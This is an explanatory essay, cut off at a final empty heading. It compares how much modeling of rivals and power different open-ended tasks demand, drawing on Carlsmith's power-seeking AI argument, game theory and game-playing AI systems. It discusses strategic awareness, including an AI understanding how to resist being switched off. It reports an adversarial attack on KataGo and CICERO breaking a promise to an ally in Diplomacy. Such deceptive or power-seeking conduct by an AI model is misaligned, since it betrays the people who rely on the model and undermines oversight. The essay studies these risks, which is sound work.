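# Competitive and Cooperative Open-Ended Tasks: How Much Strategic Modeling Each Demands

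## The question: does every open-ended task call for a model of rivals and power?

Designing a better battery and winning a contested election are both open-ended tasks. An open-ended task has a specified goal, but no known procedure for reaching it and no fixed list of permitted moves. Much of the work of engineers, doctors, campaign managers and company founders is open-ended, and AI developers want systems that can do it too. According to some arguments about the dangers of AI, a system that is good at open-ended work in the real world must learn what power and influence are useful for and how to gain more of them. That may be true of only some tasks.

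The battery designer needs to know how lithium behaves at an electrode during fast charging, which electrolytes break down in the heat, and what a factory can make at a tolerable price. She also needs to know something about people, since drivers must want the car and a regulator must approve the cell. But lithium behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it. The campaign manager is trying to win an office, which is itself a form of power. He has to understand voters, and he also faces an opponent who reads the same polls, answers his advertisements and shifts money towards whichever district he neglects. His best move therefore depends on how the other campaign will respond.

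### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, laid out a much-discussed six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability of this at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. The argument concerns systems with three properties.

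A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His list includes scientific research, engineering, political strategy, hacking and persuasion, so the battery and the election both qualify. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to choose actions that would serve them, and carries those actions out. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet this condition, because it did not choose its words for their effects. A system has *strategic awareness* if the models behind its plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

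Carlsmith offers two test questions for the third property, asking whether the system could say what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer about as well as a human can, and would use the same knowledge when planning. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind trained partly by self-play (games against copies of itself), fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

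The two questions require different kinds of knowledge. The one about computing power concerns a resource, and a system designing batteries could run into it in ordinary work whenever its simulations take too long. Only the question about the off switch involves anything like a rival, because it concerns people who would notice and react.

Carlsmith gives reasons for and against thinking that useful work requires strategic awareness. The main reason in favor is that strategic awareness seems close to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents (humans included), and recognize the available routes to an objective. People will want AI to help with their business, military and political aims, and planning of that sort takes a model of the levers of power. Carlsmith includes running scientific experiments, along with selling products and winning wars, among his examples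 of useful planning, but he leaves science out when he turns to strategic awareness in particular.

He gives two further reasons. First, the cheapest way to build a system for a task, such as training on internet text, may produce planning and awareness even if the task doesn't require them. Similarly, he says, if the only affordable wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables even though no customer wants them. Second, these properties may emerge unplanned in any sufficiently sophisticated system. Of the three reasons, he puts the most weight on usefulness.

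But many tasks do not seem to need either property, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021. His examples include translating languages, classifying proteins, and predicting how humans will respond to something. Specialized systems may need less of both. He also warns that claims of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so an AI that does the task will need the capability too" have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, had little of the big-picture understanding that one might have expected driving to require.

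That warning deserves some weight, but not much. Carlsmith calls it an impression and supports it with a few cases rather than a systematic count. Even if confident claims about what a task requires have a poor record, that isn't evidence that an election campaign can do without a model of the opponent. Another of his considerations is out of date. In 2021 he thought existing systems' lack of some combination of planning and awareness might be a clue to the economic future. In a February 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, he judged that existing AI agents already planned and acted on their plans, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to evaluate whether their search for plans included ways to gain power.

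Splitting the work among several systems makes it harder to see where strategic awareness is required. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with a set of modest components. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into jobs. No component has the goal of making the company rich. The combined system still plans with strategic awareness because the job requires it, so we should look for that requirement in the task as a whole.

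Carlsmith writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. He also remarks that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, and unskilled at hacking or persuasion, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer, though he assumes that this system is still strategically aware. His 2025 essay addresses the question more directly. In it, he holds that effective planners of more than human ability will by default understand the paths to power, but that people can likely get a large amount of useful cognitive work from systems that lack this understanding. He lists the features those systems might do without but not the work they could do, for which the obvious candidates are tasks like the battery.

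### Rivals, partners and the weather

*Strategic modeling* means representing other agents as having goals and as responding to what one does, and planning accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains the idea with a rock and a person. To kick a rock down a hill, one needs to know its mass, the slope and how firmly it sits in the ground. None of these depends on the kicker's intentions. A person sees the kick coming, steps aside, and may kick back. (The mathematician Norbert Wiener had drawn a similar line between nature and an opponent.)

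A task's *demand* for strategic modeling is how much worse the result gets if the planner must treat every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this loss measurable. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. With nobody in pursuit, the fugitive takes the safe bridge. If an armed pursuer on the far bank can guard one bridge, a fugitive who treats her as one more fixed hazard, equally likely to be at any of them, still takes the safe bridge. A pursuer who can follow that reasoning will guard that bridge and kill the fugitive.

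The best plan is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. The chance of survival is then about 60% wherever the pursuer waits. Together with the pursuer's own best mixture, this plan is an *equilibrium strategy* because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The demand for strategic modeling is the gap between this 60% and the zero chance of surviving when the pursuer predicts the choice, and there is no such gap without a pursuer.

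Having many competitors does not guarantee a large gap. In the economic ideal of perfect competition, each firm can work out how much to produce from its own costs and the market demand, treating the other firms as passive features of the environment. Real markets seldom look like this, according to the encyclopedia.

Sorting tasks by how the interests of those involved line up gives four kinds:

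- In a *game against nature* the uncertain part of the problem follows its own laws and does not aim to defeat anyone. Lithium is like this, and so is the weather.
- In a *common-interest task* several agents want the same outcome and must coordinate to reach it.
- In a *zero-sum contest* whatever one side gains the other loses.
- In a *mixed-motive task* interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in most business and politics.

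*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the vast majority of games in one standard classification are common-interest or mixed-motive rather than purely competitive, but that machine learning researchers had concentrated on conflict, especially two-player zero-sum games. Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures miscoordination and separates them from conflict between agents whose goals differ.

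None of this has much to do with how open-ended a task is. A very open-ended task may involve no opponent, while chess, whose rules fill only a few pages, is entirely about beating one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rated software and research-engineering tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark. Some of these features, such as real-time coordination, involve others, but a novel situation or a resource that can run out need not. AI agents generally struggled more with the messier tasks, though even these were tidy compared with real work. The tasks averaged about three of the 16 features, and none had more than eight.

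### Predicting people, planning around them, and seeing one's own power

Discussions of strategy often run together three abilities that can come apart.

Predicting how people behave is different from planning around their responses to oneself. A supply-chain system that forecasts demand for umbrellas does only the first, since shoppers neither know nor care about the forecast. A negotiator does the second when she considers how the other side will react to a low opening offer. Published definitions differ over whether strategic reasoning includes the second ability. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do, and counts both demand forecasting and negotiation as applications. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark built from games, also includes an understanding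 of how one's own choices will influence others' responses. Strategic modeling, as defined above, includes this understanding too, so forecasting umbrella sales doesn't qualify.

The third ability is representing one's own power as something a plan can change. Suppose the negotiator quietly buys up the other side's debts before the talks begin. She has seen that she can change her bargaining position as well as choose the best move from it. Strategic awareness falls under this third ability. People disagree about whether a system that plans around other people's responses will come to see its own power this way.

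Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but that this doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system could therefore see that power would be useful, and pass both of Carlsmith's test questions, without pursuing it.

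### The argument in five steps

People sometimes take the link between ability and awareness for granted. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, and concludes from this that superintelligence implies strategic awareness. For those three domains the assumption is easy to grant. An argument for treating other domains differently goes like this:

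1. Some open-ended tasks contain no rival.
2. Without a rival, doing a task well needs little strategic modeling.
3. So competence at open-ended tasks does not by itself bring strategic awareness.
4. Much of the value of AI lies in tasks without a rival.
5. So people could get much of that value from systems without strategic awareness.

Critics deny the first premise, arguing that rivals are everywhere. The battery laboratory, they say, competes for grants and patents as well as doing chemistry. They object to the second premise because a project with no opponent can still involve many colleagues and suppliers, each of whom will react to what the planner does.

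The third step is also open to objection, because the first two premises are about modeling other agents and the third is about understanding power. The inference works only if an AI becomes aware of power mainly through rivals, and it might do so in other ways. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes a closely related concept, an AI's understanding that it is an AI, running on a computer, among programmers whom it can model as agents. The page lists three ways of acquiring this understanding, none of which involves a rival. Programmers could teach the AI the facts, it could be general enough to learn them unaided, or it could be good enough at improving itself to become that general. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of an AI whose general ability to learn new domains could lead it to understand that it has an off switch. On this view, the battery designer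 would remain ignorant of power only while it remained narrow.

Those who reject the fourth premise think the economic value lies in competitive tasks. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) predicts that AI agents will sell their labor in markets full of other agents, and that they will have to anticipate and adapt to those agents as well as do the task well. This is a forecast, but if it is right, agents could face rivals in the market for their work even when the work itself involves none. That would cast doubt on the second premise as well as the fourth.

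The fifth step can fail even if the earlier steps hold. Systems without strategic awareness might be able to do the valuable work but still lose out to strategically aware general-purpose systems that cost less to build. Carlsmith illustrates this outcome with the example of flammable tables.

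## Problems set by nature and problems set by opponents

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist is always playing a game against disorganization, and he asked which of two kinds of devil this enemy is. The campaign manager faces the Manichaean devil, named after a religion in which evil is a power in its own right. This devil is determined to win and changes his policy if we show signs of working it out. The battery designer faces the Augustinian devil, named after Augustine, who held that evil is only the absence of good. This devil's policy may be extremely hard to discover, but it doesn't change once we have discovered it.

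The Manichaean devil bluffs, as a poker player does. Wiener took from John von Neumann's theory of games the point that a poker player has a reason to bluff beyond the pots she wins by bluffing. If she never bluffed, the others could safely fold whenever she bet high, and she would win little with her good hands. On Wiener's account, nature does not bluff, so a physicist who suspected the universe of deliberately confusing her would be wasting her time. He quoted Einstein's remark that "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean", and treated it as a statement about the foundations of scientific method.

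Wiener concluded that a physicist's success depends on her best moments, because she can take as long as she likes over her experiments and nature will not adapt to her methods. A chess player's success depends more on avoiding mistakes, since an alert opponent will punish even one, so his worst moments decide how well he does. Wiener admitted that he might be biased, having done effective work in science while carelessness kept spoiling his chess. He added that scientists need to regard nature as an honorable opponent to do science at all, and that this habit makes them easy for unprincipled people to deceive in war and politics.

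The remark about best and worst moments fits research better than engineering. One bad error in a bridge can kill people even though nobody was looking for it. An opponent searches for such errors, so a weakness that chance would expose once in a million crossings can cause a failure on the first day.

### One convoy, two kinds of danger

In a game against nature, the decision-maker faces uncertainty but no opponent trying to win. The decision-maker picks an act, the world turns out to be in one of several states, and the two together determine the payoff. Written down, this looks exactly like a two-player game, so it helps to keep the payoffs the same and change only whether the danger comes from nature or from an opponent.

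A convoy carries cargo worth 100. It can take road A, which costs 10, or road B, which costs 30. Each day one of the roads is dangerous, and a convoy that takes the dangerous road loses half the value of its cargo on average. Subtracting costs and losses from 100 gives the payoffs:

| | Danger on A | Danger on B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 40 | 90 |
| Convoy takes B | 70 | 20 |

Suppose first that the danger is a storm, which strikes A on 30 percent of days and B on the rest. Always taking A yields an average of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 90 = 75, and always taking B yields 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35, so the planner should take A every day. Since no other agent affects the result, the demand for strategic modeling is 0.

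Now suppose the danger is an interdictor, an enemy who ambushes one road a day, wants the convoy's payoff as low as possible, and notices habits. If the convoy always takes A, he waits on A and it gets 40, and if it always takes B, he waits on B and it gets 20. The most the convoy can get by always taking the same road is therefore 40.

Like the fugitive at the three bridges, the planner can do better by choosing at random. If she takes A with probability *p*, her average payoff is 70 − 30*p* when the ambush is on A and 20 + 70*p* when it is on B. The interdictor will ambush whichever route gives her the lower average. Both averages are 55 when *p* is one half, so tossing a fair coin each morning guarantees her an average of 55 wherever he waits. He can hold her to 55 by ambushing A on 70 percent of days. By the minimax theorem, a pair of plans like this exists in every two-player zero-sum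 contest with finitely many moves. The demand for strategic modeling is 55 − 40 = 15.

Good statistics would not close that gap. Suppose the interdictor has been ambushing A on 70 percent of days, and the planner treats this as a fact about the road. Both roads look equally good to her, at 55 each, and her records give her no reason to keep tossing the coin instead of settling on A. If she settles on A, he ambushes it every day and she is back to 40. She can see why the coin matters only if she models him as someone who will respond to what she does.

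Treating a storm as an opponent is also a mistake. The coin yields 55 against the storm, 20 less than always taking A.

The choice is harder if the planner has no idea how often storms strike each road. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) axiomatically studies criteria proposed for such problems. These include choosing the act with the best worst case, treating all states as equally likely, and minimizing regret, which is the gap between what one got and the most one could have got in that state. If the convoy must pick a single road, all three lead to A. But if it may also toss a coin, the worst-case rule gives the same even split as against the interdictor. The rule is well justified against him because he is trying to bring about the worst case. That justification doesn't apply to storms, so using the rule in a game against nature requires some other reason for so much caution.

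People sometimes behave this cautiously. TU Delft's *Application to Anthropology* (2010), a set of lecture slides, describes a case that the anthropologist Davenport studied in 1960. Jamaican fishermen could fish close to shore (inside), fish where a strong current sometimes ran (outside), or divide their effort between the two. Fishing outside earned £20.60 when the current was still and lost £4.40 when it ran. If the current had been an opponent, the best plan would have been to fish inside 67 percent of the time, divide the effort 33 percent of the time, and never fish only outside. The fishermen actually fished inside 69 percent of the time, divided their effort 31 percent of the time, and never fished only outside.

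But the current doesn't reason. It ran about a quarter of the time, and at that rate fishing outside would have earned £14.35 on average, against £13.30 for the cautious plan. The slides describe the £1.05 difference as an insurance premium. That seems right, since a family that cannot survive a bad month has reason enough to avoid the outside grounds. The close match is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought of the sea as an enemy.

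### Accidents and attacks

Engineers make a distinction like Wiener's between safety, which is protection against unintended harm, and security, which is protection against people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies these definitions to AI systems. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier says that a reliable program works on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to work on Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

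The phrase comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper by two Cambridge computer scientists, Anderson and Needham, about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines identify one another and authenticate transactions. These protocols are hard to get right, even though one may have only two to five messages. One published protocol contained a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, had a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen. An attacker exploits the second flaw by relaying messages between two honest users, which lets him pose to one of them as the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess against two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and relaying their moves between them.

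One of the simpler cases in "Programming Satan's Computer" shows why testing against accidents isn't enough. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form. Nobody had to break the encryption, because nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. A scratched or corrupted card would hardly ever turn into a working card for a stranger's account, so if the bank had faced only accidental faults, it could have run the machines for years without finding the flaw.

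Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raised a related objection to the view that experts can assign probabilities to terrorist attacks in the same way as to earthquakes or machine failures. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns of the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, he carries out the middle one, and the ranking is wrong because he learned of it. If he instead attempts whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even one generated at random.

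Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, he can attack one of two cities. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success in the first city and 60 percent in the second, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each. Under a standard analysis, the defender expects an attack on the second city and puts all the protection there.

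But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second city would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and goes ahead. Otherwise he attacks the first city, where he succeeds 30 percent of the time. Protecting only the second city now saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the protection saves 576,000. If his research could tell him little, the standard advice would have been correct. So the defender needs to know what her opponent can learn, which isn't a concern when preparing for an earthquake. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might also be deterred if she reveals some of her defenses.

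In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) derived a more general rule for dividing a limited budget among sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending in proportion to risk.

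### Bacteria, pilots, traffic and forged data

A rough test for telling the two kinds of problem apart is whether it would matter if the plan leaked. Leaking the convoy's timetable would not change the risk from a storm, but it would help the interdictor intercept the convoy. The test also helps with cases that don't clearly belong to either kind.

Bacteria respond to what doctors do. An antibiotic kills the susceptible ones, the resistant ones multiply, and after a while the drug stops working. A doctor who treats bacteria as fixed will therefore do badly. But bacteria can't find out which drug a doctor plans to use and prepare for it.

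Researchers have modeled this kind of response mathematically for cancer, where, as *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* notes, drugs exert selective pressure much as antibiotics and pesticides do. Oncologists usually give the highest dose the patient can tolerate, to kill as many cells as possible. But the cells in a tumor vary, so this favors those that resist the drug. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* models treatment as a leader-follower game, which economists devised for markets where one firm has more power than another. The physician leads by choosing a dose, with the patient's quality of life as the objective. The cells follow, but not as rational players, since natural selection determines which types multiply. The physician can anticipate and steer this process, while the cancer, according to *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, "can only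 adapt".

*The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* points out that the physician may not be a real player either. She has no decisions left to make during treatment if she sets the schedule in advance, including any rules for switching the drug on and off.

Treating a tumor that evolves resistance isn't strategic modeling on the definition used here, because nobody has to represent the tumor as having goals. The physician needs a law relating the dose to the growth of resistance. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* supplies one, in which a resistance trait evolves as the dose varies between zero and the most the patient can tolerate. Once she has discovered such a law, the cells won't abandon it to confuse her, and they can't hold their resistance back until it would do the most harm. They are an Augustinian devil that reacts, so the task demands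 a good model of feedback but almost no strategic modeling.

Such systems look purposeful because poorly adapted forms die out and unstable arrangements don't last, leaving those that seem designed to survive. Wiener discussed this a few pages after discussing the two devils, drawing on Darwin and on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.

Wiener had also treated a thinking enemy as a mechanism. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview (Najafi and Galison, 2003), discusses the anti-aircraft predictor he worked on during the Second World War. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Wiener's device used radar to follow the plane, built a statistical description of its recent movements, and extrapolated. It made no distinction between the pilot's habits, the plane's quirks and the wind. Officials who saw its predictions found them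 uncanny, but it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Part of the reason may be that small errors grow with time, as in weather forecasts. But a pilot also has little chance to change his mind in two seconds and plenty in twenty, so predicting him can be close to a game against nature over a short interval and a game against an opponent over a longer one.

Drivers have goals, which bacteria don't, but unlike the interdictor they don't care whether the planner fails. If an app announces that a road is clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes it with a function that assigns to each predictive model the data that would result from using it. The function is *ε*-sensitive if changing the model shifts the data by at most *ε* times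 the size of the change. When *ε* is zero, nobody reacts, and a larger value allows a stronger reaction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), which uses predicted trip times as an example, looks for models that are *performatively stable*, meaning they remain the best fit to the data after people have reacted to them.

A system can reach stability without modeling anyone's goals. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms will become stable just by continuing to learn, however people react. The result covers both traffic and people who deliberately game a classifier, because the mathematics measures how far the data move, regardless of intent.

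A stable outcome can still be a bad one. Suppose 1,000 commuters can choose between a highway that always takes 20 minutes and a side road that takes one minute for every 50 cars on it. If everyone chooses the side road, it also takes 20 minutes. The forecast is accurate and nobody gains by switching. A planner who understands what drivers want could set a side-road toll that moves half of them to the highway. The side road would then take 10 minutes, and the average trip would fall to 15. So traffic demands some strategic modeling, even though there is no opponent. Leaking the plan would do little harm, because the toll works only if drivers know about it.

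Forged data create the opposite difficulty, since they put an opponent into what looks like a purely scientific problem. A battery designer's supplier, for example, might lie about the purity of his lithium. More of his measurements will help her if his instruments are merely noisy, but if he invents the numbers, he can invent as many as she asks for and make them pass whatever checks he expects. Wiener's warning about dupes applies here. Unlike the convoy planner, though, she can test a sample herself, which makes the problem one about nature again and spares her from having to guess what the supplier is thinking. The demand for strategic modeling thus depends on how easily she can check, and it is much higher for someone who has to rely on a clinical trial that nobody can afford to repeat.

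### When a rival arrives later

A planner may also form habits in a world without rivals and keep them after a rival appears. Ten years of storm records would give the convoy excellent evidence for always taking A, but no evidence that an interdictor would arrive in the eleventh year. He could then predict the convoy's route, and always taking A would earn 40 instead of 75.

Guarding against this from the start would lower the planner's yield unless the interdictor were active often. Suppose he is active on a share *k* of days, storms decide the danger on the others, and the planner can't tell which sort of day it is. Always taking A yields 75 − 35*k*, while choosing by coin flip yields 55 regardless of *k*. Always taking A remains the better plan until *k* reaches four sevenths, or about 57 percent, and up to that point the demand for strategic modeling is zero even though an enemy is at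 work. The demand is 8 when *k* is 80 percent, and it reaches the full 15 only when the interdictor is active every day. A sensible planner would keep to A at first but watch for losses that follow her when she switches roads, which storms can't cause.

The demand for strategic modeling therefore comes in degrees, and it can change while the cargo, roads and costs stay the same, so a subject such as logistics or engineering has no fixed level of demand. Measuring a household's electricity use is a problem in physics until the customer tries to avoid paying. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment meter whose designers had protected the amount of credit on each token but not the code that set the price. People could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. In his 2001 foreword, Schneier expected electricity meters, refrigerators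 and heart monitors to go online within a few years. Strangers would then be able to reach a bedside heart monitor that had previously stood alone, even though its measuring task had not changed.

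## Why cooperation can demand more modeling of people than a contest does

The history of game-playing AI suggests that cooperating with people can require knowing more about them than competing against them does. Programs have beaten the best human players of Go and poker with next to no information about people, while similar training methods have produced partners that people can barely play with.

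### Winning without knowing the opponent

The explanation starts from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a zero-sum contest between two players, each with finitely many moves. Let *s* be the first player's plan and *t* the second player's, where a plan may involve chance, and let *V*(*s*, *t*) be her average payoff. The theorem states that

maxₛ minₜ *V*(*s*, *t*) = minₜ maxₛ *V*(*s*, *t*) = *v*

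On the left, she announces her plan and he picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, he announces first and she replies. Replying is usually an advantage, but that advantage disappears once both players may randomize. The contest then has a single value *v*, which she can secure on average whatever he does, just as the convoy secured 55 by tossing a coin. She could even publish her plan, as long as she kept the result of each toss secret.

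In a balanced game, such as two-player poker with the seats alternating, *v* is zero. A player with an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't lose on average, even to an opponent who has studied that strategy.

For small games, a computer can find the strategy by linear programming, a standard and fast method, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* For large games, researchers have used self-play. In one family of methods, two copies of a program play each other repeatedly. Each copy tracks how well every move would have done against the other's play so far, and shifts towards the moves that would have done best. In rock-paper-scissors, if one copy shifts towards rock, the other shifts towards paper, which leads the first to shift towards scissors, and so on. Their play keeps cycling, but its average settles on the equilibrium, in which each move is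 played a third of the time. According to Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

This is still strategic modeling, but a limited kind. The opponent's goal is the opposite of one's own, and the copy stands in for any possible opponent.

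AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from the rules and self-play, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. In 2017 the poker program Libratus defeated four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It used their bets only to decide which parts of its own strategy to refine overnight, and did not model what sort of players they were. Neither Libratus nor AlphaGo Zero contained any information about the world outside its game.

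One limit of this guarantee is that not losing may be a poor result. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every round. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis make the same point about games like poker in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*. When the prize goes to whoever takes the most from weak opponents, studying them helps.

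Trained systems also only approximate an equilibrium. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go system stronger than any human, and reported in 2023 that the attacker won more than 97 percent of its games, though it lost to human amateurs. It steered games into an unusual circular formation that KataGo misjudged, and human players learned to do the same. KataGo had little practice with such positions because it had trained against copies of itself, which had no reason to create them.

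The theorem's most serious limit for real contests is that it requires a complete list of moves. A company cannot list everything a rival might do, since the rival could sue it, hire away its engineers or do something nobody has thought of, so the company cannot run the self-play either. The guarantee also does not extend to three or more sides, because two of them can combine against a third. Self-play has still worked well in six-player poker, where players have little scope to cooperate.

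### Partners who already have habits

Suppose two people have agreed to meet at a railway station in a city with ten of them, but forgot to say which and can't reach each other. Any station will do if both choose it, so there are ten equally good equilibria. Two copies of a program trained together will settle on one station, depending on accidents early in training, and meet there every time. If one copy is paired with a stranger whose choice of station is unrelated to its own, the two will meet one time in ten.

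More computing can't improve on that, because nothing in the rules favors one station over another. Minimax reasoning doesn't help either, since choosing at random guarantees the same one chance in ten. Knowing that local people always meet at Central would help.

Language is an extreme case of this. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program trained from scratch by self-play in a cooperative game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention about who goes first, however well its own solution works among copies of itself.

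A newcomer could look up the fact that everyone meets at Central, just like the timetable, so knowing it isn't yet strategic modeling. The task demands more strategic modeling when the partner is also trying to work out what the newcomer will do.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all the players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own and depends on a limited supply of hints. Experienced players therefore constantly look beyond a hint's literal meaning and ask why a partner used it on that card at that moment.

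Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) tested a leading self-play program that averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its own training partner. It averaged only about 2.5 with programs trained separately by the same method, and about 9 with 20 human partners. They then trained a version whose practice partners had the card colors relabeled at random, so that it couldn't rely on arbitrary private codes. This version averaged about 16 with the same people. But people may not prefer a partner just because it scores better. When Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with a program of this newer type and with one that followed hand-written rules, the scores were similar, but the people clearly preferred the rule-based partner.

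### Allies on a board

Diplomacy is a contest in which players need to cooperate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win outright. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, and winning is almost impossible without such help, even though only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. When a game ends in a draw, a common scoring system divides one point among the players in proportion to the square of each player's supply center count, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

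A self-play program called DORA, trained without human games, became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did very well among copies of itself but badly among others. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier program that did well by starting from human play. The program learned to imitate players in 46,148 online games and searched for improvements one turn at a time. It scored 26.6 percent in 116 anonymous games against people.

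Imitation alone tends to produce weak players, and unrestricted search produces strange ones. Jacob and colleagues combined the two by having a program maximize

(expected score) − *λ* × (distance from human play)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number *λ* sets how much weight the program gives to human habit. Suppose people choose one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the rarer move is worth five percentage points more in expected score. The program plays the rarer move about 15 percent of the time when *λ* is 0.1 and about 94 percent of the time when *λ* is 0.01.

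The same combination also improved predictions of human moves. In chess, adding search to a model that imitated players rated about 1900 raised its accuracy in predicting their moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, and the gain was larger for higher-rated players. Strong players calculate as well as follow habits, so a good model of them has to include some calculation.

Bakhtin and colleagues built this into self-play. Their program, Diplodocus, assumes while planning that the other players have a range of values of *λ*, from habit-bound to calculating. It then plays as a calculating player itself, taking into account that the others don't know this about it. The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one anonymous program. The people knew a program was present but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games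 each:

| Program | How it treats the other players | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits plus varying amounts of calculation | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with different training settings | 26% |
| BRBot | Human habits only | 23% |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest and also picked one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

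The comparison with BRBot comes close to measuring the demand for strategic modeling, because BRBot learned the best reply to opponents who play exactly as the imitation model predicts and never consider what BRBot is planning. Against people, knowing their habits added 10 points (BRBot's lead over DORA), and Diplodocus's fuller model added another 3 or 4, which could be noise. In a larger set of games against other programs, BRBot scored 18 percent, DORA 13 percent and the two Diplodocus versions 28 and 29 percent, with standard errors of only about 1 point. Some of the larger gap between BRBot and Diplodocus in those games may reflect better prediction, since the imitation model blunders more often than people do.

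In the full game, players also negotiate. Meta's CICERO, announced later in 2022, combined planning of this kind with a language model trained on players' messages. Before writing to another player, it predicted what everyone would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It chose a plan for itself and one for the other player to follow, then generated a message to match. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored 25.8 percent, about twice the average of its human opponents.

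Meta designed CICERO to be largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues (2023) disputed that it behaved that way. In one game it promised to defend England in the North Sea after agreeing with Germany to attack there. Libratus also bluffed, but it could do so without modeling what its opponents believed about an alliance.

### When partners see different things

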